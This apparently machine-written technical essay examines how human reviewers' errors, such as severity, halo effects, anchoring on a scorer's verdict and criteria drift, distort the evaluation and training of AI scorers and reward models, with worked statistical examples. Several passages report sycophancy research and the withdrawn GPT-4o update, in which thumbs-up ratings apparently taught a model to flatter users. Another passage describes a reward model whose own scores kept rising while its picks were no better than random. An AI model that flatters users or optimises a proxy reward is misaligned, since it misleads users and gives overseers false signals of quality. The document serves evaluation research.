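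Paying reviewers per label encourages them to rush, especially when most answers are acceptable and approving them unread is usually right. But removing the time pressure wouldn't prevent every error. The DiagnosUs contests had no time limit and awarded prizes for performance on images with known answers, yet people still missed more than a third of the cancerous cells when these were rare in the feedback. Scoring people by accuracy may have encouraged these misses, because when four-fifths of cells are healthy, "healthy" is the safer guess in a doubtful case.

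### Criteria that change during grading

Reviewers sometimes change their standards deliberately. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine practitioners using EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades, and selects automated checks that match those grades. People needed criteria to grade, but grading also changed their criteria. Some added a criterion when they saw a new kind of failure, and some reinterpreted an existing one. The researchers call this criteria drift.

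Unlike the students on the mock ethics board, these people were usually improving their standards, but their early and late labels still followed different rules. Suppose a reviewer labels 50 outputs and adopts a new rule at the 30th. If the rule would have reversed three of the first 29 decisions, a scorer that applies the final criteria perfectly will match only 47 of the 50 labels, or 94%. The obvious remedy is to regrade the early outputs.

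The study had nine participants and no comparison group, so it shows that criteria drift occurs but not how common it is. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) provides some larger-scale evidence. Its 1,500 participants said how important they considered qualities such as factuality and fluency, then talked to AI models and said how much those qualities had influenced their choice of response. The two sets of answers were only weakly correlated. Criteria drift would produce this result, but Kirk and colleagues note that the topics, the models or the design of the questions could also explain it.

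A rubric can change even when reviewers' standards haven't. Liu and colleagues added a missing step to the rubric for their group-conversation scorer, but their reviewers had probably been using that criterion already.

### Halo effects and surface features

In a halo effect, one quality of a thing affects how people rate its other qualities. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed students one of two filmed interviews with the same college instructor, who behaved warmly in one and coldly in the other. Students who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent more appealing.

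Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had AI models write answers in more and less assertive styles. Annotators were less likely to notice factual errors in the more assertive answers. Style could also have changed how many errors the answers contained, so the researchers compared the annotators' judgements with their own more careful checks.

Length has a similar effect. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied the explanations that accompanied a model's answers. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers even when the answers were no more accurate. Participants estimated the chance that an answer was correct instead of approving or rejecting it, but people will presumably approve an answer more readily if they are more confident in it. Kirk and colleagues tried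 to limit this problem by instructing every model to respond in 50 words or fewer.

People also like answers that agree with them. Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, compared correct responses with persuasive ones that endorsed a user's misconception. People usually preferred the correct response, but they chose the flattering one a sizeable minority of the time. Those choices are more worrying than they would be if both responses had been correct.

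Even a modest bias can substantially change a reviewer's decisions. Suppose a confident tone raises the harsh reviewer's impression of every answer by half a standard deviation. On the scale above, the reviewer's false-approval rate would rise from 10% to 22%, and sensitivity from 80% to 91%. If all answers had the same confident tone, this would look like ordinary leniency. If only some did, the reviewer would be strict with hesitant answers and lenient with confident ones, and a colleague who reacted the same way would agree with the resulting mistakes.

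### Seeing the scorer's verdict first

Some labelling tools show reviewers the scorer's verdict and ask them to confirm or correct it. This can cause anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first judgement one sees. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 annotators on subjective labelling tasks. Annotators who saw a language model's suggested labels often adopted them, which changed the overall distribution of labels. Language models appeared to perform significantly better when evaluated against these labels. The suggestions made annotators more confident but not faster.

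The running example shows how large the inflation can be. Working independently, the harsh reviewer and the scorer agree on 74% of answers, with a kappa of 0.38. If the reviewer instead sees the scorer's verdict first and adopts it in half of the cases where they would have disagreed, agreement rises to 87% and kappa to 0.67, although the scorer has not changed. The reviewer also catches only 18 of the scorer's 40 false approvals, down from 36 when working alone.

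A scorer that tossed a coin for each answer would benefit even more, matching an independent reviewer half the time and this anchored reviewer 75% of the time. The inflated figure partly measures how often the reviewer gives way, which a team can't work out from the labels alone. The team can measure the scorer fairly by hiding its verdict until the reviewer has recorded their own, or by showing the verdict for only a random half of the outputs, which also reveals the size of the effect.

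### Are some preferences made up on the spot?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that reviewers often have no view of the output, not even a distorted one as the explanations so far have assumed. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or constructed a preference from whatever the question brought to mind. If the same is true of AI labelling, some labels contain little or no information about what the reviewer values.

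Ghafouri and colleagues looked at 683 pairs of ratings, each pair given by one person to similar items, and in 136 of them (20%) the scores differed by at least 15 points. Their most striking example comes from Kirk and colleagues' PRISM dataset, where one person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale to the same reply to "Hello".

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because in 71 of the 136 cases the person had rated two different responses, which might reasonably have received different scores. When the researchers kept only the cases with identical responses, 65 remained, and when they also required the same model, 44 remained. An appendix gives an inconsistency rate of 55% for the same dataset and similarity threshold, but from a pool of nearly 44,000 pairs. This pool may also include many different responses to the same prompt, because up to four models answered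 each opening message in PRISM.

Some of the 44 cases may not be repeat judgements either. After the opening turn, PRISM participants rated two responses from the same model together, and short replies could easily have been identical. Participants used a slider that showed no numbers and had no guidelines on what counted as good. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of scale adds noise to each person's ratings.

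Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as showing no underlying preference and 14 as showing preferences constructed on the spot. They based this partly on whether they could imagine anyone having a stable preference about the content. They put all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings, in the "no preference" group. They treat this pattern as support for their categories, but their coding rules largely guaranteed it. They acknowledge that the coding is interpretive and that a sample chosen for inconsistency can't show how common such cases are.

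They also examined whether wording changes people's ratings, using PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were. For three pairs of prompts that made essentially the same request, 17% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and 0.

| Pair of requests | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording | Differed by more than 30 points |
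|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs executives' education | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding flaws in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding reactor controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

Only the reactor pair shows a clear shift in one direction. For the app pair, many individuals changed their ratings but the average barely moved, which is also what random inconsistency would produce. Nobody rated an identical prompt twice, so there is no baseline for random inconsistency. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and a reader could reasonably find one reactor request more alarming than the other.

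According to the paper, removing the more inconsistent annotators would reverse the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Annotators counted as inconsistent if their ratings of different prompts on the same theme varied widely compared with random selections of their own ratings. Someone who carefully rated a mild prompt 20 and a severe one 90 could therefore count as inconsistent. The result shows that the choice of annotators affects the verdicts, but not that the removed annotators lacked real preferences.

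Asking people the same question twice gives better evidence of instability. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, people rated six moral dilemmas, and again six to eight days later. On average, 49% of the ratings changed and 14% crossed the midpoint of the scale, enough to turn an approval into a rejection or the reverse. In the earlier study of personalised ChatGPT answers, people did not repeat 32% of their choices when asked again after three days.

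Even these results can't show whether people had a preference. Leaving ties aside, the 32% could come from people who had a settled preference on every pair but chose against it a fifth of the time. It could also come from people who had no preference on 64% of the pairs and chose at random on those, but always followed their preference on the rest. A third round of choices would not distinguish these explanations, because 52% of pairs would get the same answer all three times under both. With four rounds, answers would split evenly on 15% of pairs under the first explanation and 24% under the second.

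Few teams will ask anyone to label an output four times. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest a check that requires less labeling: repeat 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between. This would identify reviewers whose labels are unstable, but not explain why. If several reviewers reverse themselves on the same output, the cause is more likely to be the output or the rubric than any one reviewer's carelessness.

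## How do reviewers' errors change the scorer?

When a developer checks a scorer against a reviewer's labels, a mistake by the reviewer either makes a correct score look wrong or hides a mistake by the scorer. If the developer also uses the labels to set a threshold or train a model, the reviewer's mistakes can change which outputs the scorer approves.

### The scorer's apparent error rates

The equation for the scorer's approval share also works for a reviewer. With the running example's prevalence of 80%, the two reviewers' approval rates are

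lenient: 0.86 = 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.50

harsh: 0.66 = 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.10

The scorer approves 90% of the acceptable answers and 20% of the unacceptable ones. A developer who has only the lenient reviewer's labels would estimate the scorer's sensitivity from the 860 answers the reviewer approved, of which 760 are acceptable and 100 are not. If the scorer's and the reviewer's errors are conditionally independent, the scorer approves 684 of the acceptable answers and 20 of the unacceptable ones. Its sensitivity therefore seems to be 704 out of 860, or 82%, instead of 90%.

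The lenient reviewer rejected the other 140 answers, although 40 of them were acceptable. The scorer approves 36 of those 40 and 20 of the 100 unacceptable ones, so its apparent false-approval rate is 56 out of 140, or 40%.

| | True value | Against the lenient reviewer | Against the harsh reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer's sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Scorer's specificity | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
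| Sensitivity minus false-approval rate | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.35 |

The scorer's specificity looks worse when measured against the harsh reviewer's labels, even though this reviewer is the better of the two at telling good answers from bad. The harsh reviewer rejects 340 answers, 160 of which are acceptable. The scorer correctly approves 144 of those 160, but each counts as a false approval because the reviewer rejected it. If a developer responded by making the scorer stricter, the main effect would be to reject more good answers.

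The last row of the table, often called Youden's index, measures how well the scorer separates good answers from bad. Under conditional independence, a reviewer's errors multiply it by

reviewer's own index × prevalence × (1 − prevalence) ÷ (reviewer's approval rate × reviewer's rejection rate)

The result is 0.60 for the lenient reviewer and 0.50 for the harsh one. More labels from the same reviewer would only give more precise estimates of the wrong rates.

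### Correcting the scorer's approval rate

The formula that turned the scorer's 76% approval share into the true 80% is called the Rogan–Gladen correction, after the two researchers who published it in 1978. With the apparent error rates, it gives

lenient: 0.86 = (0.76 − 0.40) ÷ (0.82 − 0.40)

harsh: 0.66 = (0.76 − 0.53) ÷ (0.88 − 0.53)

The developer has in effect defined an acceptable answer as one that this reviewer approves, so each corrected result estimates that reviewer's approval rate. The uncorrected 76% was closer to the truth than either.

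Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, doesn't use the two error rates. It starts with the scorer's approval share on all the outputs and adds the average difference between the reviewer and the scorer on the calibration set:

estimate = scorer's approval share + (reviewer's approval share − scorer's approval share on the calibration set)

With perfect labels the result is 0.76 + (0.80 − 0.76), or 80%. With the lenient reviewer's labels it is 86%, and with the harsh reviewer's it is 66%, the same as before.

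The two methods differ when the product changes after calibration. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction remains unbiased if prevalence changes but the scorer's error rates do not, whereas prediction-powered inference can become biased. That advantage depends on correct labels. Suppose a team calibrates the scorer on the running example, and the chatbot then gets worse, so that only 50% of its answers are acceptable. The scorer approves 55% of the new answers, and the two methods give these estimates of prevalence:

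| Source of the calibration labels | Rogan–Gladen | Prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who is always right | 50% | 59% |
| Lenient reviewer | 36% | 65% |
| Harsh reviewer | 6% | 45% |

The Rogan–Gladen estimates no longer match even the reviewers' approval rates, which would be 72.5% and 45% on the new answers. When the labels contain errors, the scorer's apparent error rates depend on the share of good answers, so rates measured on the old answers don't apply to the new ones. A team with unreliable labels should therefore recalibrate when answer quality changes, even if the scorer stays the same.

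### How many labels a correction needs

A corrected estimate is uncertain because both the approval share and the scorer's error rates come from samples. Let *p* be the prevalence, *s* the scorer's sensitivity, *f* its false-approval rate and *a* its approval share on *n* outputs. If the calibration set has *m*₁ acceptable and *m*₀ unacceptable outputs, the approximate variance of the Rogan–Gladen estimate is

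[*a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + *p*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *p*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀] ÷ (*s* − *f*)²

Scoring more outputs shrinks only the first term. Lee and colleagues build a confidence interval from this formula, with minor adjustments for small samples. In simulations with 1,000 scored outputs and 200 labels, their 95% interval contained the true prevalence about 95% of the time. An interval based on the raw approval share almost never contained it, except at a few values of prevalence.

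Their estimate that about 200 labels can narrow the interval to less than ten percentage points assumes a favourable case. The scorer approves 30% of outputs and has a false-approval rate of 30%, so the corrected prevalence is zero, and the method cuts off the part of the interval below zero. Even then, their formula seems to require about 360 labels, split evenly between the two kinds of output, so the 200 may be a count for each kind. If the same scorer approved 70% of outputs, the method would need about 550 labels.

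A team could also ignore the scorer and estimate prevalence from the human labels alone. With 200 randomly chosen, error-free labels and an unlimited number of scored outputs, the running example gives these large-sample intervals:

| Method | Width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 12.8 points |
| Human labels alone | 11.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 9.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with a tuned weight | 8.4 points |

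The Rogan–Gladen correction is the least precise here, even though the scorer has rated every output. Lee and colleagues find that at 50% prevalence, a scorer must be right at least 85% of the time on both kinds of output before the correction beats human labels alone. The same formula gives 89% at 80% prevalence. None of the seven language models they tested as scorers met the condition on a benchmark of human preferences between chatbots, though one did on an easier benchmark.

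*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for exam questions with known answers. Eight models each judged the answers of the other seven, making 56 pairs. Only six pairs would have needed fewer human labels to calibrate the scorer than to check answers directly, and none would have when the questions included images. One scorer was right on 84% of another model's answers, compared with about 81% for approving every answer, and would have needed four times as many labels as direct checking.

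Prediction-powered inference is more promising. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that it has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. The tuned version multiplies the scorer's contribution by a weight, which is about 0.61 in the running example and close to zero for a useless scorer. With the best weight, the tuned version can't do worse than human labels alone in large samples, although estimating the weight from a few labels adds some uncertainty.

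Reviewers' errors bias the Rogan–Gladen estimate and also make it less precise, because they shrink its denominator, *s* − *f*. In the running example, the interval would be about 27 points wide with 200 labels from the lenient reviewer and about 31 points wide with 200 from the harsh one.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a small denominator is especially dangerous when a team compares two products using one calibration set. In a test on biology questions, one scorer had a Youden's index of 0.38 on one model's answers but only 0.09 on another's. With a shared calibration set, the correction could rank the worse model first with high confidence. Fiedler recommends reporting the index for each model before trusting a comparison. A low index might reflect a poor scorer or poor labels, and the index alone can't distinguish between them.

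### Correcting for the reviewers' errors too

In an appendix, Choi and colleagues extend the correction to human reviewers who make mistakes. If the team knows the lenient reviewer's error rates, it can first correct the reviewer's approval rate:

0.80 = (0.86 − 0.50) ÷ (0.95 − 0.50)

It can then recover the scorer's rates from two shares that it can count directly. The scorer and the reviewer both approve 70.4% of answers, and the scorer alone approves another 5.6%. Let *X* be the share of answers that are acceptable and approved by the scorer, and *Y* the share that are unacceptable and approved by the scorer:

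0.704 = 0.95*X* + 0.50*Y*

0.056 = 0.05*X* + 0.50*Y*

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *X* = 0.72, so *Y* = 0.04. Since 80% of answers are acceptable and 20% are not, the scorer's true sensitivity is *X* / 0.80 = 90% and its true false-approval rate is *Y* / 0.20 = 20%.

The main difficulty is that few teams know their reviewers' error rates. A reviewer who approves 86% of answers could be the lenient reviewer judging a set in which 80% are acceptable, or a careful reviewer, with a sensitivity of 95% and a false-approval rate of 5%, judging a set in which 90% are acceptable. Choi and colleagues conclude that one label per output generally isn't enough to identify the true share of acceptable outputs without further assumptions or more reliable verdicts on some outputs.

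Expert verdicts used to estimate a reviewer's error rates may be more useful on their own. Suppose an expert panel gives correct verdicts on 100 randomly chosen answers, and the team uses them to estimate the lenient reviewer's error rates. The interval for prevalence would be about 26 points wide, however many other answers the reviewer labelled. The 100 verdicts alone would give an interval of about 16 points.

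Correcting the scorer's rates also assumes conditional independence. In the running example, under this assumption, the lenient reviewer would approve 20 of the scorer's 40 false approvals. If a confident tone misleads both the reviewer and the scorer, and the reviewer actually approves 30, the two equations give the scorer a sensitivity of 93% and a false-approval rate of 9%. Those figures look plausible, but the true false-approval rate is more than twice as high.

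If the reviewer and the scorer shared as many mistakes as possible, the scorer would approve nothing that the reviewer had rejected. Its apparent false-approval rate would be zero, even though it approves 40 bad answers. The corrected rate would be −42%, which is impossible, so the team would at least know that an assumption had failed.

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) provides evidence of this effect. The researchers tested systems that detect when an AI answer is unfaithful to its source documents, first against human-verified labels and then against several kinds of faulty labels. One system was a language-model scorer with three worked examples in its prompt.

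| Test labels | Scorer's measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| Verified by humans | 73.8% |
| 15% wrong, using the labels of dissenting annotators | 71.6% |
| 15% wrong, using dissenting labels chosen at random | 68.4% |
| 15% wrong, flipped at random | 65.6% |
| 25% wrong, from a language model with nearly the same prompt | 93.0% |

The scorer appeared most accurate when measured against the least accurate labels. It would have matched those labels only about 62% of the time if its errors had been unrelated to theirs. Labels from dissenting annotators lowered the measured accuracy less than randomly flipped labels did, probably because people and scorers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult answers.

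The inflated figure came from a language model's labels, so it may not be typical of human reviewers. But reviewers who see the scorer's verdict before giving their own could produce labels with a similar problem.

### Setting a threshold from biased labels

A reviewer's severity affects the scorer most directly when the developer uses that reviewer's labels to set a pass threshold. Suppose the scorer gives each answer a number, and the numbers for good and bad answers follow normal distributions with the same spread. The developer moves the threshold until the scorer approves the same share of answers as the reviewer.

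| Threshold | Acceptable answers approved | Unacceptable answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 720 of 800 | 40 of 200 |
| Matched to the lenient reviewer | 777 of 800 | 83 of 200 |
| Matched to the harsh reviewer | 640 of 800 | 20 of 200 |

The scorer ranks answers equally well in all three rows, but it approves four times as many bad answers with the lenient reviewer's threshold as with the harsh reviewer's.

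Choosing the threshold that agrees most often with the labels can be even worse. The lenient reviewer approves half of all unacceptable answers, so if conditional independence holds, even the worst answer has a 50% chance of approval. No threshold could then match this reviewer's labels more often than approving everything, which matches 86% of them. The original threshold matches only 79%.

A developer can largely avoid this problem by choosing the threshold with the highest apparent Youden's index. Under conditional independence, a reviewer's errors shrink the index by the same factor at every threshold, so the lenient and harsh reviewers' labels would both lead to the threshold with the highest true index. However, the index gives equal weight to the scorer's sensitivity and specificity, which may not suit a product where false approvals are especially harmful. The method also fails if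 the reviewer and the scorer make the same mistakes.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested a related idea on reward models, using human comparisons of two responses on a seven-level scale. The researchers trained the model and the boundaries between levels together. When they shifted some or all of the labels by one level, the boundaries moved to compensate, and the model's average score on a benchmark stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 for the original labels.

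This result is an exception to the idea that systematic errors always do more damage than random ones. But the benchmark tests whether a model prefers the better response, and a shift in the boundary between approval and rejection need not affect that. A scorer that approves or rejects outputs uses that boundary to decide, so if it learns a reviewer's severity, it will apply that severity to every new output.

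### Random errors and learnable patterns

The difference between random and systematic errors matters most in training. Suppose 80% of a chatbot's hesitant-sounding answers are acceptable. A reviewer who mislabels a random 20% of the hesitant answers will approve 68% of them, so a scorer trained on enough of these labels will still learn that hesitant answers are usually fine. Now suppose the reviewer dislikes the tone and rejects 60% of the acceptable answers, along with all the unacceptable ones. The reviewer then approves only 32%, and the scorer will learn to reject hesitant answers. More labels from this reviewer would make the scorer reject them more reliably, and it would get a higher score for this on a test that used the same reviewer's labels.

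Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, demonstrated this with simulations in which they knew the correct labels. They generated 3,000 items, each with one feature and one of five labels, then added errors to imitate human coders. They made 200 versions of the labels, with agreement ranging from a kappa of 0 to 1. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the faulty labels and tested it on the other 1,000 items twice, once against the faulty labels and once against the correct ones.

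With random errors, the network was more accurate than it appeared. It learned the real relationship even when kappa was very low, but its correct answers counted as mistakes whenever the test labels were wrong. More training data can therefore offset much of the effect of random errors on what a scorer learns, but a larger test set with the same error rate won't correct its measured accuracy.

In the other condition, the simulated coders overused the least common label, and the results reversed. The network learned this bias, and because the test labels shared it, measured accuracy was too high when kappa was low. If the feature predicted the correct label very strongly, the inflation began when kappa fell below about 0.55. With a moderate or strong relationship, it occurred at kappa values between 0.67 and 0.8, which many researchers tolerate. With a weak relationship, it could occur even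 above 0.8.

The closest equivalent in approve-or-reject labelling is a harsh reviewer of a good chatbot, who overuses "reject", the less common label. The kappa values probably don't carry over, since the simulation used five roughly balanced labels and a single feature. But the general result doesn't depend on those details: a high kappa can't rule out a bias that a model can learn.

Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking only at the items on which two coders disagree and testing whether one coder's labels predict the other's. That test is useless with approve-or-reject labels, because when two reviewers disagree, one label always determines the other. They also suggest simulating the suspected kind of error to see how much it changes the scorer, which is more practical here.

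### Preference labels and reward models

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models with 86 million and two billion parameters on human choices between two responses, after randomly swapping between 0% and 50% of the choices. Swapping 10% reduced the smaller model's accuracy on pairs of responses by only 0.9 percentage points. The margin, the average difference between the scores of the better and worse responses, was more sensitive. It halved when about 16% of the choices were swapped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

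A simple case shows why the two measures differ. If 90% of people prefer response A and 30% of the labels are swapped, 66% of the labels still favour A. A model trained on them will rank A first, but with less confidence.

Random errors also strengthened the scorer's bias toward longer responses, even though the swaps themselves did not favor length. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half were swapped. Swapping half the labels removed all their information about quality, and the model relied on length instead.

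Wu then chose which 30% of the labels to swap. Swapping labels on the pairs with the largest margins left most of the signal intact, while swapping them on the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it. In the smaller model, 23% of preferences flipped in the first case and 40% in the second. The second result matters because real errors are probably more common on close calls. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) likewise argues that disagreement in preference data is concentrated on complex or ambiguous prompts.

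However, Wu's selective test is an extreme case, because reviewers are unlikely to get every close call wrong. The original labels were also far from perfect. In a separate experiment, Wu's participants agreed with labels from the same dataset only 56% of the time.

To see whether the damage affected a product, Wu used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, then scored the choices with a reward model trained on the original labels. When half of the labels were swapped, the responses picked by the resulting model were no better than random picks. Yet that model's own scores kept rising as it had more responses to choose from, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought the responses were improving.

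Not all the evidence shows that patterned errors do more damage than random ones. In the hallucination study, the researchers also trained a detector on labels that were 15% wrong. Performance fell slightly, and they found no significant difference between random flips and real annotators' errors. There was a possible difference in plain accuracy, which stayed at about 73% with random flips and fell to 68–70% with the annotators' errors. But this was a weak test of directional bias, because those errors were dissenting labels from a trained team and did not necessarily reflect a consistent preference for one kind of answer.

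Scorers that used the labels only as a few examples in a prompt barely changed. With three examples, their accuracy was between 73% and 74% whichever labels were used. A developer who revises a prompt may therefore be less affected by scattered label errors than one who trains a model. But a mistaken rule in the prompt would apply to every output.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that errors are most dangerous when they shift labels in one direction, occur on particular kinds of prompt, and are shared by reviewers working under the same conditions. A reward model would then learn the shift as if it were a real preference. The argument is plausible and fits Reidsma and Carletta's simulations, but the paper offers a framework for audits and does not measure the effect experimentally.

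### Thumbs-up ratings and the GPT-4o update

The withdrawn GPT-4o update is the best-known case in which a bias in feedback may have reached a product. OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025 and began to reverse it three days later. The update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs ratings, which OpenAI considered useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

A thumbs-up can mean that an answer was correct or merely that it was pleasant to read. If users approve agreeable answers too readily, their ratings contain a systematic error that a model can learn. In OpenAI's view, its main reward signal had been keeping flattery in check until the GPT‑4o update weakened that signal. In its first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

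OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of the ones it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because the users in its small trial, which also relied on thumbs ratings, seemed to like it.

The case doesn't prove that thumbs ratings caused the flattery, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI has published no experiment that removes one change at a time. There is stronger evidence that the checks failed. OpenAI has since said it will add tests for sycophancy to its release process and will be willing to block a release over expert testers' concerns, even when user ratings are good.

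## How can harsh and lenient reviewers be identified?

A harsh or lenient reviewer can shift a scorer's pass threshold or teach a reward model a false preference, so a team should find such reviewers before it uses their labels. Teams usually compare approval rates, measure each reviewer's agreement with colleagues (using kappa) or with the rest of the panel, and add items with adjudicated answers to the queue without telling reviewers which ones they are. Some of these checks show only that a reviewer is unusual, not whether they approve too much or too little.

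### What kappa conceals

Even a comparison with the correct verdicts can hide the direction of a reviewer's errors. For the 1,000 answers in the running example, it gives these figures:

| | Lenient reviewer | Harsh reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa against the correct verdicts | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Accuracy | 86% | 82% |
| Good answers wrongly rejected | 40 | 160 |
| Bad answers wrongly approved | 100 | 20 |

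The harsh reviewer is less accurate than the lenient one but has a higher kappa. Because the harsh reviewer approves fewer answers, they would match only 60% of the correct verdicts by chance, against 72% for the lenient reviewer, so kappa subtracts less for chance agreement. The kappa scores also don't show that the lenient reviewer mostly errs by approving bad answers and the harsh one by rejecting good ones.

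Kappa with colleagues has the same weakness. Suppose a moderate reviewer joins the panel, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-approval rate of 20%, and makes errors independently of the other two. A more useful check is to count how often each reviewer dissents when the other two agree:

| Reviewer | Average kappa with the other two | Approves when both others reject | Rejects when both others approve |
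|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.29 | 87 of 160 | 31 of 580 |
| Moderate | 0.35 | 25 of 98 | 69 of 618 |
| Harsh | 0.32 | 11 of 84 | 155 of 704 |

The three reviewers have nearly equal kappas, but they clearly differ in how they dissent. The lenient reviewer approves more than half of what both colleagues reject, and the harsh one rejects 22% of what both approve.

In *Rater effects*, an editorial on tests that people mark by hand, Eckes (2017) objects to agreement coefficients partly because they describe a group of raters and don't diagnose individual members. Eckes also distinguishes between comparing a rater with other raters and comparing them with benchmark ratings agreed on by experts. The dissent counts compare reviewers with each other, so they depend on who else is on the panel. A reviewer who is right 95% of the time, working with two lenient colleagues, would reject 84 of the 772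 answers that both colleagues approved and approve only four of the 52 that both rejected. That reviewer would look harsh, although most of the 84 rejections would be correct.

Hidden items with adjudicated answers avoid this problem, provided the adjudicators are right. They can also show both error rates, but only if they include enough bad outputs. With 100 hidden items in the usual proportions, only 20 would be bad, and the 95% confidence interval for the lenient reviewer's false-approval rate would extend about 22 percentage points either side of 50%. Using 50 good and 50 bad items would reduce that to 14 points. However, an unusual mix can shift reviewers' standards if they get feedback on the hidden items, as Epping and colleagues found with images of blood cells.

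### Approval rates when the work differs

Approval rates show which reviewers are harsher or more lenient, even when the correct verdicts are unknown. The comparison is fair if reviewers label the same outputs, or large random samples from the same source. Otherwise, it can put reviewers in the wrong order. Suppose a lenient reviewer labels answers from a chatbot that is right half the time, and a harsh reviewer labels answers from one that is right 95% of the time. The lenient reviewer might approve 72.5% of answers and the harsh reviewer 76.5%, which would make the harsh reviewer look more lenient.

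The same confusion can hide a change in the product. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews by video. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches on qualities such as latency, audio and conversation structure. Reviewer A scored some of every batch. Reviewer B joined in May and scored roughly half of each batch from then on.

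Within the same batches, B's overall scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's. The batch a recording came from explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, and batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%. The agent improved from early May to early August, but the raw average score rose by only 0.13 standard deviations because B's arrival offset most of the gain. After Zhang and Esposito adjusted for who had done the scoring, the rise was 0.48.

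The adjustment assumes that B didn't systematically receive the worse recordings in each batch. Two checks give it some support. A's scores, which need no adjustment, rose at a similar rate, and support tickets complaining about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to technical complaints. Neither check can rule out an effect from the mix of candidates, which changed over the period.

### Separating quality from severity

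Comparisons within batches work well for two reviewers. When a larger group of reviewers has rated only some of the same outputs, researchers often use a many-facet Rasch model, which estimates the quality of every output and the severity of every reviewer together. John Linacre published it in 1989 as an extension of a model for school tests. In that earlier model, the chance of a correct answer depends on the student's ability minus the question's difficulty (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*).

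For approve-or-reject labels, the output takes the student's place and the reviewer takes the question's. The odds of approval are the chance of approval divided by the chance of rejection, so an 80% chance means odds of four to one. The model sets the natural logarithm of these odds:

log-odds of approval = output's quality − reviewer's severity

Output quality and reviewer severity are both measured in logits. If an output has a quality of 2, a reviewer with a severity of −1 approves it 95% of the time, one with a severity of 0 approves it 88% of the time, and one with a severity of 1 approves it 73% of the time. Each extra logit of severity divides the odds of approval by about 2.7.

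Nobody observes quality directly, but it cancels out when two reviewers label the same output. Subtracting one reviewer's equation from the other's leaves only the difference in severity. If their errors are conditionally independent, it follows that among the outputs on which they disagree,

(number only A approves) ÷ (number only B approves) ≈ *e*^(B's severity − A's severity)

In the running example, the lenient reviewer approves 242 answers that the harsh reviewer rejects, and the harsh reviewer approves 42 that the lenient reviewer rejects. The natural logarithm of 242 ÷ 42 is 1.75, so the harsh reviewer is about 1.75 logits more severe, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.4 to 2.1. Swapping the two counts would reverse the sign of this estimate but leave kappa unchanged. With 50 shared answers in the same proportions, the counts would be about 12 and 2, and the interval would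 run from 0.3 to 3.3.

A constant gap of 1.75 logits doesn't describe these two reviewers perfectly, because the gap is 1.56 on good answers and 2.20 on bad ones. With a constant gap, the basic model would predict that the harsh reviewer approves 77% of good answers and 15% of bad ones, but the true figures are 80% and 10%. The harsh reviewer is better than the lenient one at telling good answers from bad, and the basic model has no term for that difference.

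Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, list equal consistency across raters among the model's strong assumptions. Their version multiplies the difference between quality and severity by a slope that varies from rater to rater. A steeper slope means that the rater's chance of approval rises faster as quality improves. This would suit the harsh reviewer, but estimating a slope as well as a severity requires more labels.

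### From approvals to rating scales

On a rating scale, the model compares each category with the one just below it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which discusses tests of how well people work with AI, gives the standard form. In the terms used here, it is

log(chance of category *k* ÷ chance of category *k* − 1) = quality − criterion's difficulty − reviewer's severity − threshold *k*

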